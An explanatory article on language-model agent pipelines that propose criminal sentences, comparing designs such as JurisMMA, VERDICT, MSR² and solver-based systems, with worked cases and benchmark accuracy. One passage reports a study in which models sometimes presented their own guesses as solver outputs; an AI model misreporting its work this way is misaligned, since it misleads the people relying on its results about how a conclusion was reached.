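# Automated criminal sentencing with language-model agents: accuracy, failures and due process

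## What a sentencing decision is and where language models enter it

In criminal sentencing, a court sets the punishment for a person it has found guilty. Automated sentencing uses software for some of that work. The software may be a program that calculates a score for a judge to read before deciding, a program that does the arithmetic of a sentencing guideline, or a group of language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text and write text in reply to instructions) that read a case and propose a prison term. Some courts already use the simpler tools. The language-model systems are mostly research projects, and researchers have tested most of them on Chinese judgments, so their designs tend to follow how Chinese courts decide sentences.

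### From the facts to a prison term

In September 2021 a man named Deng, in Hunan Province, defrauded a victim of 50,000 yuan by offering timber he did not own. After his arrest he confessed, repaid the loss and obtained the victim's forgiveness. *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses his case to show what a sentencing program has to work out.

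A sentencing decision starts with the facts and then the charge, which here was fraud under Article 266 of China's Criminal Law. The charge determines the statutory range, which is the minimum and maximum sentence the law allows. Under Article 266, the range is up to three years' imprisonment if the amount is "large" and three to ten years if it is "huge". The article gives no figure for either word, so the judge used a notice from the Hunan High People's Court, under which 50,000 yuan is "huge". The range was therefore three to ten years. Deng's confession and the victim's forgiveness were sentencing factors, which are facts that raise or lower a sentence, and they reduced the term to three years, the bottom of the range.

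Deng's judgment goes straight from the range to the term. China's national sentencing guidelines put more steps in between, and *Structuring Judicial Discretion in China* (Roberts and Pei, 2016) describes those in the 2014 version. The court picks a starting point from the basic elements of the offence. It then raises that figure to a "base" sentence to reflect the sum involved, the number of offences or the harm done. Last, it adjusts the base sentence for factors outside the criminal act that bear on blame, such as a guilty plea or an earlier conviction. For ordinary robbery, the statutory range is three to ten years, and the starting point for someone with no earlier robbery conviction is between three and six. Suppose a court starts at 48 months and goes up to 60 because the victim suffered minor injuries. The 2014 version allows at most 10% off for a guilty plea, and the full reduction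 would give 54 months.

Percentages like this are unusual. Under the same guidelines, an offender aged 14 or 15 has the sentence cut by 30% to 60%, and the more serious kinds of repeat offending normally add 10% to 40%. The 2014 guidelines covered 15 common offences. Their successor, in force since July 2021, covers 23, as Luo (2021) reported for the news agency Xinhua. Programmers understandably find such a scheme inviting, though the arithmetic is easier than the rest of the task. Chen and colleagues point out that the thresholds are scattered across judicial interpretations and local rules, and that some factors call for judgment. Whether a theft was pickpocketing, for instance, depends on whether the place was public and whether the victim was carrying the property.

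Courts in England and Wales also sentence in steps, but with less arithmetic. Under the Sentencing Council's guidelines, a court first places the offence in a category based on the offender's culpability and the harm caused, then takes the starting point and range for that category. In the Council's *Blackmail* guideline, in force since April 2025, the middle level of harm has a starting point of four years, two years or one year, depending on culpability. The four-year starting point has a range of two to eight years. The court then adjusts the sentence within the range for aggravating and mitigating factors. The guidelines list these factors but, according to Roberts and Pei, give a weight to only one, the guilty plea.

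A US federal judge begins sentencing by calculating a range of months under the federal guidelines. Each offence has a numerical level, which rises or falls with the details of the crime. The final level and the defendant's criminal history together determine the range on a grid. The range is only advisory. The judge next considers broader factors that Congress wrote into the sentencing statute, and may go above or below the range because of them. Between these two steps, judges used to consider whether the guidelines themselves allowed a "departure" from the range. The U.S. Sentencing Commission, which writes the guidelines, removed departures from November 2025. Its *2025 Amendments in Brief* (2025) explains that judges had come to rely more and more on the statutory factors instead.

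### One judgment or a separate hearing

Countries also differ in when sentencing happens. Chinese criminal procedure has no separate stage for it. Roberts and Pei note that the first step of the Chinese method, finding the starting point, is also a decision to convict. A 2020 guideline loosened this a little. Courts should now keep the sentencing procedure relatively independent within the trial, and defendants and victims may suggest a sentence and give their reasons (Xinhua, *China issues revised guideline on penalty measurement procedures*, 2020). South Korean courts likewise announce guilt and sentence in one judgment.

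In the United States and England, a sentencing hearing follows the finding of guilt. The U.S. Sentencing Commission describes federal sentencing as a public proceeding in which the judge has a presentence report on the offence and the offender, and makes findings of fact on the record. A tool that informs the sentence can therefore be used after guilt is settled and before the judge decides the sentence, and the defence has an opportunity to respond to it. Where a court decides guilt and sentence together, a program that proposes a prison term does so while the defendant may still be denying the crime. If the program assumes guilt, it leaves out one of the two questions the court has to decide.

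### Discretion, and how far judges differ

All of these systems leave the judge some freedom of choice, called discretion. Discretion lets a court treat a desperate thief differently from a professional one, but it also means that two judges may sentence the same thief differently. Lawyers call such differences sentencing disparity.

In 2006 Xu Ting withdrew more than 170,000 yuan that was not his from a faulty cash machine in Guangdong, China. The trial court treated this as theft from a financial institution and sentenced him to life imprisonment, which was within the statutory range. After a public outcry, his sentence was reduced to five years in 2008. Roberts and Pei use the case to illustrate the inconsistent sentencing that led the Supreme People's Court to write guidelines. They add that nobody could measure how widespread the inconsistency was, because China had no comprehensive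 sentencing database.

Sentencing disparity is hard to measure because no two real cases are identical. Uhl and Pickett (2025), in *Noise in judicial decision-making*, avoided this problem by studying a Polish exam in which 232 judicial candidates sentenced the same case. The candidates had 390 minutes to read a court file of more than 100 pages, decide on a sentence and justify it. Their careers depended on the result, so they had good reason to take care. According to the Cambridge Institute of Criminology, 54% chose a suspended prison sentence, 30% community service, 9% immediate prison and 5% a fine. Prison terms ran from a few months to several years. Differences between cases can't explain this variation, since everyone read the same file. However, the candidates were working alone on paper. Experienced judges, who hear lawyers argue and know what their colleagues usually do, may well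 agree more.

The best evidence on how sentences for real defendants vary between judges comes from American federal courts, where many courthouses assign cases at random. Over enough cases, each judge should get a similar mix, so lasting gaps between their average sentences must come from the judges. Anderson, Kling and Stith estimated that the expected gap between two typical judges was 17% of the average sentence, or 4.9 months, just before the federal guidelines took effect, and 11%, or 3.9 months, in the guidelines' early years. In 2005 the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in *United States v. Booker*. Yang (2013), in *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*, linked more than 600,000 defendants to their judges. Before *Booker*, being assigned a judge one standard deviation harsher than the courthouse average added 2.6 months to a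 defendant's sentence. After two further rulings in 2007 weakened appeal courts' control over sentences, it added 5.3 months. The two studies measure different gaps, so their figures are not directly comparable. The trend continued after Yang's data ended. The U.S. Sentencing Commission (2019) found that over the 13 years after *Booker*, the spread between judges grew in 25 of the 30 cities it examined.

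Disparity of this size is the main argument for bringing machines into sentencing. A program does not get tired, and its approach to punishment does not change from one courtroom to the next. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on algorithms and judges, argues more cautiously that algorithms use only the recorded inputs but may apply them more consistently. A judge also sees things that are not recorded, which may be signs of real remorse or irrelevant impressions of the defendant's manner.

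The argument is weaker than it first looks. The American figures suggest that binding rules reduce disparity without any machine, and that disparity returns when the rules become optional. Consistency is also a limited virtue, since a program that gave every thief twice the right sentence would be perfectly consistent. The law is also meant to allow some variation. *Judicial Sentencing Prediction Based on Hybrid Models and Two-Stage Learning Algorithms* (2025), a study of Chinese injury cases, treats a difference of up to 20% of the actual sentence, or two months if that is more, as ordinary judicial discretion. The 20% comes from the sentencing guidelines and the two months from interviews with judges. On a 36-month sentence, that allows about seven months either way. The Polish candidates differed by far more than this, since they could not agree on whether the penalty should be prison.

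Besides reducing disparity, another motive is saving time. Kang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Multi-Agent Empowered Legal Judgment Prediction*, list greater judicial efficiency among the benefits of predicting judgments by machine, and mention the pressure of growing caseloads on courts. The two aims can conflict, because a court that wants to save time has less reason to examine each proposal closely.

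### Agents, pipelines and legal judgment prediction

In this field, an agent is a language model with one role, a set of instructions and sometimes tools, such as a search engine for statutes. The survey *LLM Agents in Law* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an agent from a language model on its own by its planning, memory and use of tools. With tools, an agent can look up the law instead of relying on what the model retained from its training. The agent in *LegalEvolver* (2026), for example, can search 491 articles of criminal law as well as precedents, judicial interpretations and sentencing guidelines.

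A pipeline is a fixed sequence of agents and ordinary programs that turns the text of a case into a proposed judgment. The language model that the agents run on is called the backbone. Kang and colleagues built a pipeline with six roles, including a junior judge, a chief judge and a defendant who may appeal. They ran it mainly on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and also ran the same roles on a smaller Chinese model. A test result therefore applies to the pipeline running on a particular backbone, and the backbones in published tests are often well behind the best current models.

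Researchers usually test these systems on a task called legal judgment prediction. The input is a fact description, a summary usually taken from the finished written judgment. *VERDICT* (2026), which describes a pipeline that imitates a panel of judges, defines the output as a triple, *j* = (*a*, *c*, *t*), consisting of the articles of law, the charges and the prison term. The term *t* is one of eleven bands of time. Chen and colleagues have their model produce a specific term, then convert it to a band for scoring. In both cases, the correct answer is the court's actual decision.

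Language models can also be used for a single step of sentencing. *Tasks over Application Manuals* (2026) gave models case summaries from 250 American federal court records and asked for the exact total offence level under the statutes and guidelines of the right year. This calculation is only the first part of a federal sentence, and the model never proposes a prison term. Unlike most sentences, its answer is right or wrong under published rules.

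### Predicting a sentence and recommending one

People use the word "prediction" for two different things in this area. A risk score, such as the American tool COMPAS, forecasts whether a defendant will be rearrested, miss a court date or be convicted again, based on recorded characteristics such as age, current charges and criminal history. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that most risk tools in use rely on fairly old statistical methods, often little more than a weighted sum of a few factors, rather than on anything like a language model. A risk score does not specify the length of a sentence. A judge who reads "high risk" still has to decide what sentence to impose and weigh the risk against aims such as deterrence and retribution, on which the score has no bearing.

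Legal judgment prediction forecasts what a court will do, while a recommendation proposes what the court ought to do. Researchers can check a risk score by waiting to see who returns to court, though imperfectly, since not everyone who reoffends gets caught. They can check a predicted sentence against the one the court imposed. They have no such record for checking a recommended sentence, so someone has to argue that it is lawful and fair.

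Xu Ting's case shows how much predicting a sentence can differ from recommending one. A perfect predictor of the trial court in 2007 would have answered "life imprisonment" and been scored as correct, but that answer would have been a terrible recommendation.

A recommended sentence and a predicted one are easy to confuse because the model's output looks the same in both cases. One prompt in *LLMs on Trial* (2025), a study of fairness in language models, instructs the model to act as a judge who knows Chinese law and give a sentence in months. Read literally, that is a request for a recommendation, but anyone who scores the reply against the court's actual sentence is treating it as a prediction. A good score then shows that the model imitates the courts well, including any flaws in their sentencing.

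Predictions can still be useful as recommendations. If courts ought to treat like cases alike, the usual sentence for a kind of case is a sensible starting point, and a model trained on thousands of judgments may predict that sentence better than a new judge would. But past sentences may have been too harsh, or harsher on some defendants than on others. They also go out of date. Courts in 2016 were applying the 2014 guidelines, so a model trained on judgments from that year learned from sentences given under those guidelines.

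A model's influence on a sentence depends on what it gives the judge. In the lightest use, it supplies information, such as a risk score, a list of similar cases or a guideline calculation, and the judge still has to decide the sentence. A recommended sentence goes further, because the judge starts from the model's number and has to find a reason to depart from it. A drafted judgment goes furthest. *ChJGBench* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese courts, tests whether models can write whole judgments, including the sentence. Liu and colleagues describe the human as the final arbiter in legal systems that keep a person in the loop, and a judge who signs a draft formally keeps that role. But the draft also contains the reasons for the sentence, which a defendant has to challenge on appeal.

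## How a pipeline of agents turns a case text into a proposed sentence

Deng's fraud case is useful for comparing pipelines because one provincial rule determines most of his sentence. Chen and colleagues gave the case to PLJP, an earlier system that combines a language model with a search for statutes and similar cases. PLJP cited Article 266 correctly but missed the Hunan notice on what counts as a "huge" amount. It therefore used the range of up to three years and proposed one to two years, but the court had given three.

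Missing a sentencing factor would probably have caused a smaller error. The judgment gives no base sentence, but suppose it was 48 months. One guideline in the example allows up to 40% off for an offender who compensates the victim and obtains forgiveness. The full reduction would give 29 months, but the bottom of the range is 36, so the sentence would be 36. A pipeline that overlooked the forgiveness and took off 10% for the confession would propose 43. On these figures, missing the factor adds seven months, while missing the rule takes one to two years off the sentence and puts Deng in the wrong range.

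Pipelines differ in which step must supply the Hunan rule and whether any later step would reveal that it is missing. Role-based pipelines assign agents courtroom roles and rely on one agent to correct another. Rule-engine pipelines use the language model mainly to read the facts and leave the rules to a conventional program.

### JurisMMA: a trial in six stages

Kang and colleagues modelled their pipeline, JurisMMA, on the course of a Chinese criminal case. Its six roles are the Junior Judge, Senior Judge, Chief Judge, Assistant, Legal Counsel and Defendant.

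In the first stage, extraction, the Junior Judge reads the whole case text and notes who the defendant is, what the crime involved and the motive. The Senior Judge compares the notes with the text, adds missing information, such as a timeline, and writes a summary. Deng's confession, repayment and forgiveness all came after the crime and don't fit easily under any of the Junior Judge's headings, so they may reach the summary only if the Senior Judge adds them.

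In the second stage, the Assistant uses the summary to search a library of 438 articles of criminal law with interpretations from the Supreme People's Court, 483 charges and 46,365 past cases. It converts texts into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and takes the ten closest statutes and the ten closest definitions of charges. For precedents, it also counts matching words. Kang and colleagues do not list provincial guidelines among the library's contents, so the Hunan threshold would have to come from a precedent that mentions it.

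The Chief Judge gives the first judgment in the third stage. It picks the charge that best matches both the extracted facts and the charges in the retrieved precedents, then works out a term of *L* months:

*L* = Base(*C*) + *D* − *δM*

Base(*C*) is the statutory base sentence for the charge *C*. *D* is an adjustment for precedents. To calculate it, the pipeline measures how the facts of each precedent deviate from the present case, multiplies each deviation by a weight *γ*, and adds up the products. *M* is the number of mitigating factors, and *δ* is the reduction for each.

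Base(*C*) depends only on the charge, which does not work for fraud. Taking a "large" amount and taking a "huge" amount are the same charge with different sentencing ranges, so *D* has to make up the whole difference. *D* assumes that a difference in facts converts into months by simple multiplication, and that the search found suitable precedents. If the closest frauds come from provinces with a higher threshold, they are poor comparisons for Deng's case. The precedents' own sentences do not appear in the formula, even though *D* is meant to capture their influence.

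The last term takes the same number of months off for each mitigating factor, regardless of the sentence's length, whereas China's guidelines use percentages. The number of factors can also be ambiguous, since Deng's repayment and the victim's forgiveness could count as one factor or two. With a base of 42 months, no adjustment for precedents and three months off per factor, counting them as one alongside the confession gives 36 months. Counting them as two gives 33, which is below the bottom of the range, and the formula has no step to prevent that.

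*Adaptive Sentencing Prediction with Guaranteed Accuracy and Legal Interpretability* (2025) expresses the official method as a formula more faithfully than Kang and colleagues do. It keeps the order of starting point, base sentence and adjustments, gives each factor its own weight, and uses a function to keep the result within the statutory range. Kang and colleagues give no values for *γ* or *δ* and rely on a language model to work out the sentence, so their equation may be closer to a description of the reasoning they want than to a calculation a judge could check.

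The remaining stages make up the appeal. The Defendant agent may accept the judgment or object to it. An objection is valid if it conflicts with the judgment and the case text supports it. The Legal Counsel turns valid objections into a brief and adds supporting laws, and the pipeline scores the brief for factual and legal support. If the score reaches a threshold, the same Chief Judge that gave the first judgment repeats the extraction and the search, with that judgment and the brief as extra material, and gives a final judgment.

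An appeal of this kind could correct a missed factor. If the first judgment ignored the forgiveness, the Defendant agent could find it in the case text and object. That agent has no reason to object to the missing Hunan rule, because the mistake makes Deng's sentence too short, and JurisMMA has no prosecutor to object instead. A missing rule that hurt the defendant could also go uncorrected, because the counsel uses laws that the Assistant has already found, and a new search happens only after the brief succeeds.

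### VERDICT: a draft, a supervisor and a memory

In *VERDICT*, one agent reviews a draft judgment before another gives the final one. First, a clerk agent lists the defendant's intent, acts and their consequences, under instructions not to name a charge. An assistant retrieves statutes that resemble the facts, keeps about five, and may add others it knows from training. A drafting judge then writes the draft judgment, which a supervisor either approves or rejects with advice. The drafting judge tries again after a rejection, but after three rounds the draft goes forward even if the supervisor still objects. A presiding judge then gives the final article of law, charge and term.

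In the paper's example, the loop corrects a wrong charge. In January 2025 a man named Zhang, drinking at a public barbecue stall, hit a stranger with a beer bottle because the stranger had looked at him. The victim had a minor injury, and the drafting judge proposed Article 234, intentional injury. The supervisor rejected the draft because attacking someone in a public place over a look was mainly an offence against public order. The second draft used the correct article, 293, "picking quarrels and provoking trouble".

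Unlike the drafting judge, the supervisor has a memory of earlier cases. This memory contains an archive of precedents with the reasoning behind them, and short rules that a language model distils from the archive. The paper calls these rules micro-directives, a term from the legal scholars Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett. In Zhang's case, the useful rule was that venting anger in a public place points to Article 293.

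The model writes these rules once enough new cases have accumulated. It first summarises what cases with the same outcome have in common, then compares cases under the same statute that involve different reasoning, and adds conditions and exceptions. A rule's confidence rises when the rule helps to verify a draft and falls after rejections. The pipeline merges duplicates and deletes rules whose confidence falls too low. For each new case, it looks up three precedents and three rules.

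A case enters the archive only if the pipeline's answer matched the court's. The archive therefore needs a steady supply of decided cases and inherits any flaws in them.

The loop is a much weaker check on the prison term. According to the prompts in the paper's appendix, the drafting judge proposes only an article number and an explanation, and the supervisor checks whether that article fits. The presiding judge sets the length of the term, in months, after the last check. The main text mentions rejecting a draft that breaks a micro-directive on sentencing, but under the printed prompts the draft doesn't include a proposed sentence.

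This gap would affect Deng's case. Article 266 applies whether 50,000 yuan is "large" or "huge", so the supervisor could approve the draft before any agent has settled the sentencing range. The presiding judge can consult the memory, where a rule distilled from Hunan fraud cases might supply the threshold. Otherwise, the mistake enters at the final step, which no agent reviews. A human reader could catch it if the presiding judge names the range in its explanation, but the prompt requires only a brief account of the reasoning.

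Other pipelines divide the work differently. *JusticeAxis* (2026) includes a pipeline with one agent for each element of the offence and a judge agent that applies the law, and *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) adds a defence lawyer to argue against guilt. Extra roles help most when they add something new, such as VERDICT's memory or an instruction to argue the other side. A second agent with the same backbone model and search results as the first is likely to miss the same Hunan notice.

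### MSR²: one model that searches while it reasons

Chen and colleagues' system, MSR², uses a single small model, Qwen3-8B, without dividing the work into roles. They trained the model to pause during its reasoning and search 51,784 statutes, about 1,200 legal books, 10.7 million criminal judgments and 200 official sentencing guidelines from provinces and cities. For each query, the model specifies the type of source and receives the top three results, then continues reasoning with the retrieved text.

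In Deng's case, the model first listed the sentencing factors, including the amount, the victim's forgiveness and the admission of guilt. It then searched for the fraud statute and found Article 266. Because the article doesn't define "large" or "huge", the model searched the guidelines and found the Hunan rule, which gave it the right range. A third search found that compensation with forgiveness allows a reduction of up to 40%. The model proposed a sentence of three years, the same as the court's.

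A reader can easily check the second search, which PLJP lacked, in the record. If the model had gone directly from Article 266 to a prison term, the reader would know that it had skipped the threshold, even without knowing what the Hunan threshold is. The arithmetic is harder to follow because the record gives no starting point or base sentence in months. Only one sentence, about harm, blame and remorse, connects "up to 40%" to "three years".

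The model learned this behaviour through reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model makes many attempts and the training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Here the model made eight attempts at each case, and the training compared each attempt with the average of the eight. The score, or reward, was

*R* = 0.8 × *O* + 0.2 × *P*

*O* is 1 if the proposed term falls in the same band as the court's and 0 otherwise. *P* grades the list of sentencing factors from 0 to 1. Without *P*, an attempt that reached the right band through bad reasoning would get full marks. The penalty for bad reasoning is still fairly mild, since a term in the right band scores 0.8 even if the list of factors is worthless. A perfect list with a term in the wrong band scores 0.2.

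A larger model, Qwen3-32B, grades each list of factors from 1 to 10 by comparing it with the facts of the case, taking off three to five points if a key factor contradicts them. To test the grader, Chen and colleagues had three legal experts mark the lists for 200 cases. The model's marks had a correlation of 0.59 with the experts' combined marks, almost as high as the 0.64 among the experts themselves, who evidently disagreed a good deal about what makes a good list.

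The reward doesn't depend on whether the model found the right rule. The model learns to search for thresholds only because doing so tends to lead to the right band. Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to reward the reasoning more directly in *JPO*. They trained one model to write out four steps (facts, statute, charge and sentence) and rewarded it when neighbouring steps were consistent. For the last step, they compared the proposed term with the usual terms for that charge. One to two years is probably quite ordinary for fraud, so PLJP's wrong answer for Deng might score well on this check. A separate reward for closeness to the court's actual term would have to correct it.

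### L4L: statutes in a form that a solver can apply

The pipelines described so far all rely on a language model to apply the law, and the model may apply a rule correctly in one case and fail to apply it in the next. A rule-engine pipeline puts the rules in a program. *Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes one, first named L4M and later L4L. It was developed by a group in Singapore and Australia, separate from the group that built MSR².

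L4L relies on a solver named Z3. A solver takes a set of logical and arithmetic statements and works out whether they can all be true at once. Before L4L sees any cases, a language model translates the criminal code into such statements. Each article becomes a condition for whether it applies at all, and each clause becomes a narrower condition with a range of penalties attached. In this style, the rule for Deng would look roughly like this:

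fraud(*x*) and province(*x*) = Hunan and amount(*x*) ≥ 50,000 → penalty(*x*) = 3 to 10 years

Two agents then read the case. One has instructions to maximise the chance of conviction and the other to maximise the chance of acquittal. Each lists facts, with a confidence between 0 and 1, and the articles it identifies as relevant. Another model translates both lists into statements for the solver and labels each statement with the agent it came from. If the statements contradict each other, the solver returns the smallest set that conflicts, and the agent responsible has to revise or drop them. After three such rounds a human lawyer can step in. Once the statements are consistent, a judge model writes the verdict and the sentence.

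The paper uses the case of a man named Gong, who sold 2 grams of methamphetamine and six tablets for 1,000 yuan. The prosecuting agent stressed that he had reoffended within five years, and the defending agent stressed the small quantity and his full confession. The solver tried the clauses of the drug-trafficking article from the most severe down. The quantity was too small for the first two clauses, and the third required serious circumstances, but none were listed. The fourth applied, which allowed up to three years. The judge model then proposed two years, while the actual court had imposed one year and two months.

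In setting that sentence, the solver only ruled out anything above three years. It is also designed to find the lowest penalty the guidelines permit, but the example shows no guideline that would produce two years, and that figure came from the judge model. L4L therefore makes the choice of range much easier to check, but the exact number of months is about as hard to check as in the other pipelines.

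In *Bridging Legal Expertise and LLMs*, Shen, Liu and colleagues describe a system that proposes only a sentencing range. Legal experts wrote its rules, which cover one Chinese offence, causing a serious traffic accident. The language model only answers factual questions from a list of 19 items, such as how many people died and whether the driver fled. A network of "and", "or" and "not" operations then combines the answers to select one of three ranges: under three years, three to seven, or more than seven. The researchers chose not to produce an exact number of months because, they argue, a program that jumps straight to one ignores the steps of the official method.

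### The Korean drink-driving system

*Neuro-Symbolic AI for Korean Criminal Law* (Lee, 2026) applies the same division of labour to fines. In South Korea, prosecutors can request a fine for a minor traffic offence based on documents alone, without a trial. Lee's design would help them calculate the fine and draft the request, but it has not been built, so nobody has measured how well it works. It would start from police records, such as the breath-test result and the interrogation record, whereas most of the Chinese systems start from the summary in a finished judgment.

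A language model reads these records and lists the sentencing factors, and it must cite the passage that supports each one. In Lee's example, the blood alcohol level is 0.12%, and the model lists "high risk to public traffic safety" because the incident report describes a crash into the median barrier. The prosecutor would see the factor on one side of the screen and the highlighted passage on the other. Every factor starts as unconfirmed, and only those the prosecutor confirms go to the solver.

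The solver first uses the alcohol level to choose the type of offence. A level from 0.08% to just under 0.20% is Type 3, with a basic fine of 5 to 8 million won. It then counts the special aggravating and mitigating factors, and moves the case to a higher range of fines if there are more aggravating factors or a lower range if there are more mitigating ones. In a tie, factors about the act outweigh factors about the person. The solver recommends imprisonment for drivers who don't qualify for a fine, including Type 3 drivers with three similar convictions in the past five years.

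The result depends heavily on the confirmation step. Lee's driver faces the basic fine if the prosecutor rejects the crash as an aggravating factor, and moves into the higher range if the prosecutor accepts it. With a second aggravating factor and nothing to offset it, the program recommends prison. The solver only counts factors, so a person has to decide whether hitting a barrier on this road, at this hour, created a "high risk".

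Showing the source passage protects well against invented factors, because a prosecutor can quickly compare each factor with its passage. It protects less well against omissions. If the model overlooks a mitigating factor, the system shows no passage for it, and the prosecutor has to know the file well enough to notice. The design also gives this check only to the prosecution.

### What a solver guarantees

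Given the confirmed factors and the encoded rules, Z3 will produce the same range every time, and it will be the range those rules require. Language models offer no such guarantee even for simple sums. Lee writes that the resulting range is "guaranteed to be free of hallucination", but this guarantee covers only the calculation from inputs to output.

The model can still get the facts wrong. If it misread Deng's 50,000 yuan as 5,000, the solver would apply the correct rule to the wrong amount without reporting an error. Chen, Cai and colleagues acknowledge that mistakes in identifying people or conditions carry through their whole pipeline.

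The encoded rules can be wrong too. If someone encoded the threshold for a "huge" fraud as 100,000 yuan, the solver would put Deng in the range of up to three years, the same mistake PLJP made, and supply a proof for it. Lee's own algorithm may contain a small error. It raises the maximum fine by half when aggravating factors clearly dominate, but by then it has already recommended prison for any drink-driver who meets that condition, so the increase never happens. This may be a harmless leftover. The solver would not flag it either way, because a rule that never applies does not create a contradiction.

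Two studies from outside criminal law suggest that encoding errors are common when language models write the rules. In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, Vernie and Grabmair (2026) had nine leading models encode the same ten provisions of EU law, then used a solver to find cases on which the encodings gave different answers. Encodings with similar structures did not reliably give the same answers. Some of the disagreements matched real controversies among legal scholars, which means an encoding had adopted one side of an open legal question without flagging it.

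*Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on whether a clause in a confidentiality agreement implied, contradicted or left open a given statement. When the best model translated the text and the Z3 solver did the reasoning, the answer matched the human label in 74.5% of cases. In some translations the model added assumptions that the contract did not contain. When asked to report what the solver would conclude, every model sometimes presented its own informal guess as a solver result. A pipeline therefore has to run the solver and pass on its actual output. The error rate may not carry over to criminal statutes, partly because a money threshold is easier to encode than a confidentiality clause.

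Testing can catch some of these errors. *Which Changes Matter?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes LexGuard, a successor to L4L. LexGuard checks the encoded rules for contradictions and for conditions so broad that they exclude almost nothing, then runs known cases to see whether the expected clauses apply. A single decided fraud case from Hunan with an amount near the threshold would expose a wrong figure for "huge". LexGuard also links every extracted fact to a passage in the case text, as Lee's design does.

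Testing can't remove discretion, because legislators leave some terms open on purpose, and L4L's designers concede that fixed rules can't fully capture them. In practice, whoever fills in the inputs decides whether such a term applies. The solver receives "serious circumstances" only as true or false, so a contestable judgment looks like any other fact.

### Where a reader could catch the missing rule

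The table follows the Hunan threshold through the four systems that aim to predict a Chinese prison term.

| System | Source of the Hunan threshold | What sets the months | Where its absence would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| JurisMMA | A retrieved precedent, if one mentions it | The Chief Judge agent | The Assistant's search results, before the first judgment |
| VERDICT | A stored precedent or distilled rule | The presiding judge agent | The final explanation, if it names the range |
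| MSR² | A search of local guidelines | The same model | The search record, which would have no guideline after Article 266 |
| L4L | The encoded clause for "huge" amounts | The judge model, within the solver's range | The clause itself, next to the Hunan notice |

A missed factor is easier to spot than a missed rule in all four. The forgiveness is in the case text, so a reader can compare the text with the list of facts extracted at the first step. The Hunan notice is not in the case text, so a reader has to know that a local threshold exists or see a record that points to the need to check for one, as MSR²'s does. JurisMMA's search results would help only a reader who noticed that something was missing from them.

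The two families also fail differently. A role-based pipeline may find the Hunan threshold for Deng and miss it for the next defendant, depending on which precedents the search returns, so a reviewer who checks one case learns little about another. A wrong threshold in a rule engine affects every Hunan fraud whose amount falls between the wrong figure and the right one. This error is worse until it is fixed, but a lawyer can find it by reading one line, and correcting that line prevents it in all later cases.

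That advantage comes with narrower coverage. Shen and colleagues' rules handle one offence, and Lee's algorithms handle a few traffic offences, while JurisMMA can choose among 483 charges without a hand-written rule for each. L4L tries to combine the advantage with broader coverage by having a language model encode the rules, which brings back the risk of encoding errors. The local guidelines behind MSR² alone run to 200 documents. For a rule engine to cover them, someone would have to encode and test each one, then revise it whenever a province changes a threshold.

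## Accuracy on benchmarks of past cases

PLJP gave Deng the wrong sentence, but one case isn't enough to tell how often a system is wrong. Researchers measure this by running systems on hundreds or thousands of decided cases and counting how often their answers match the courts'. On Chinese cases, the best systems usually pick the right article and charge but get the prison term right less than half the time. Systems score much higher on a newer test with cases from 18 countries, but it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from better models.

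### The test cases

Most Chinese studies use CAIL2018, a large set of criminal cases from China Judgments Online, the official website where Chinese courts publish their decisions. Researchers often use only some of these cases. To test MSR², Chen and colleagues removed cases that ended in a death sentence, life imprisonment or no prison term, along with cases involving more than one charge or article of law. They sampled 82,138 of the rest and kept a tenth for testing. Because every remaining case ended in a prison term, the test doesn't cover the decision whether to imprison someone, on which the Polish candidates disagreed badly.

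CAIL2018 is old enough that a language model may have read its judgments, including the sentences, during training. Kang and colleagues built a more recent dataset, JurisMM, from 150,000 judgments from 2014 to early 2024. They balanced the mix of offences and removed cases under articles that legislators had since amended, which left 101,544 cases. *VERDICT* introduced CJO2025, which contains only judgments from after 1 January 2025. The models in that study were trained only on earlier text, so they could not have memorised the answers. JurisMM's older cases offer less protection against memorisation.

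### How to score a prison term

Interval accuracy, the usual measure, sorts prison terms into about ten bands, such as six to nine months, nine to twelve months and over ten years. A prediction counts as correct if it falls in the same band as the court's sentence. If a court gave ten months and a system proposed eight, the prediction counts as wrong, although the study of Chinese injury cases would treat a two-month gap as ordinary discretion. A prediction of fifteen years counts as correct when the court gave eleven, because both are over ten years. A miss by one band also counts the same as a miss by eight.

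Log distance compares terms in proportion. For two terms of *s* and *s′* months, *JusticeAxis* defines it as

ℓ(*s*, *s′*) = |log(1 + *s*) − log(1 + *s′*)|

With natural logarithms, mistaking 12 months for 24 gives an error of 0.65, and mistaking 120 months for 132 gives 0.09. The first mistake therefore counts about seven times as heavily, even though both would add a year to the defendant's sentence.

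Researchers often rescale log distance so that 1 is a perfect score, which makes poor answers look good. If the longest possible sentence is 180 months, a system that proposed 28 months whenever the court gave 12 would score about 0.85. JurisMMA scores 0.848 on a measure of this kind.

*AgentsBench* (2025), which describes a pipeline modelled on a Chinese bench of professional and lay judges, gives a different formula. It takes the logarithm of the gap in months, so a 12-month error lowers the score equally whether the court's sentence was one year or ten. The pipeline's score of 86.3% with GPT-4 probably does not come from this formula. In the paper's example, the agents proposed 54 months and the court had given 58. On a 180-month scale, that proposal would score only 0.69 under the printed formula, but 0.99 under the one in *JusticeAxis*.

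The same study shows that closeness to the court's sentence can be weak evidence of legality. Each test case came with the correct charge and the text of the article, so the agents only had to set the term. Three legal professionals reviewed a sample of 100 outputs, and *AgentsBench* with GPT-4 passed their legality check only 56.5% of the time.

### Choosing the law and setting the term

The table gives interval accuracy for prison terms and plain accuracy for articles and charges. Chen and colleagues used CJO22, a smaller set of 1,698 cases with longer fact descriptions, as an extra test.

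| System | Test cases | Article | Charge | Prison term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JurisMMA with GPT-4o | JurisMM | 87% | 88% | 41% |
| VERDICT | CAIL2018 | 85% | 82% | 40% |
| VERDICT | CJO2025 | 91% | 86% | 46% |
| MSR² | CAIL2018 | not tested | not tested | 46% |
| MSR² | CJO22 | not tested | not tested | 44% |

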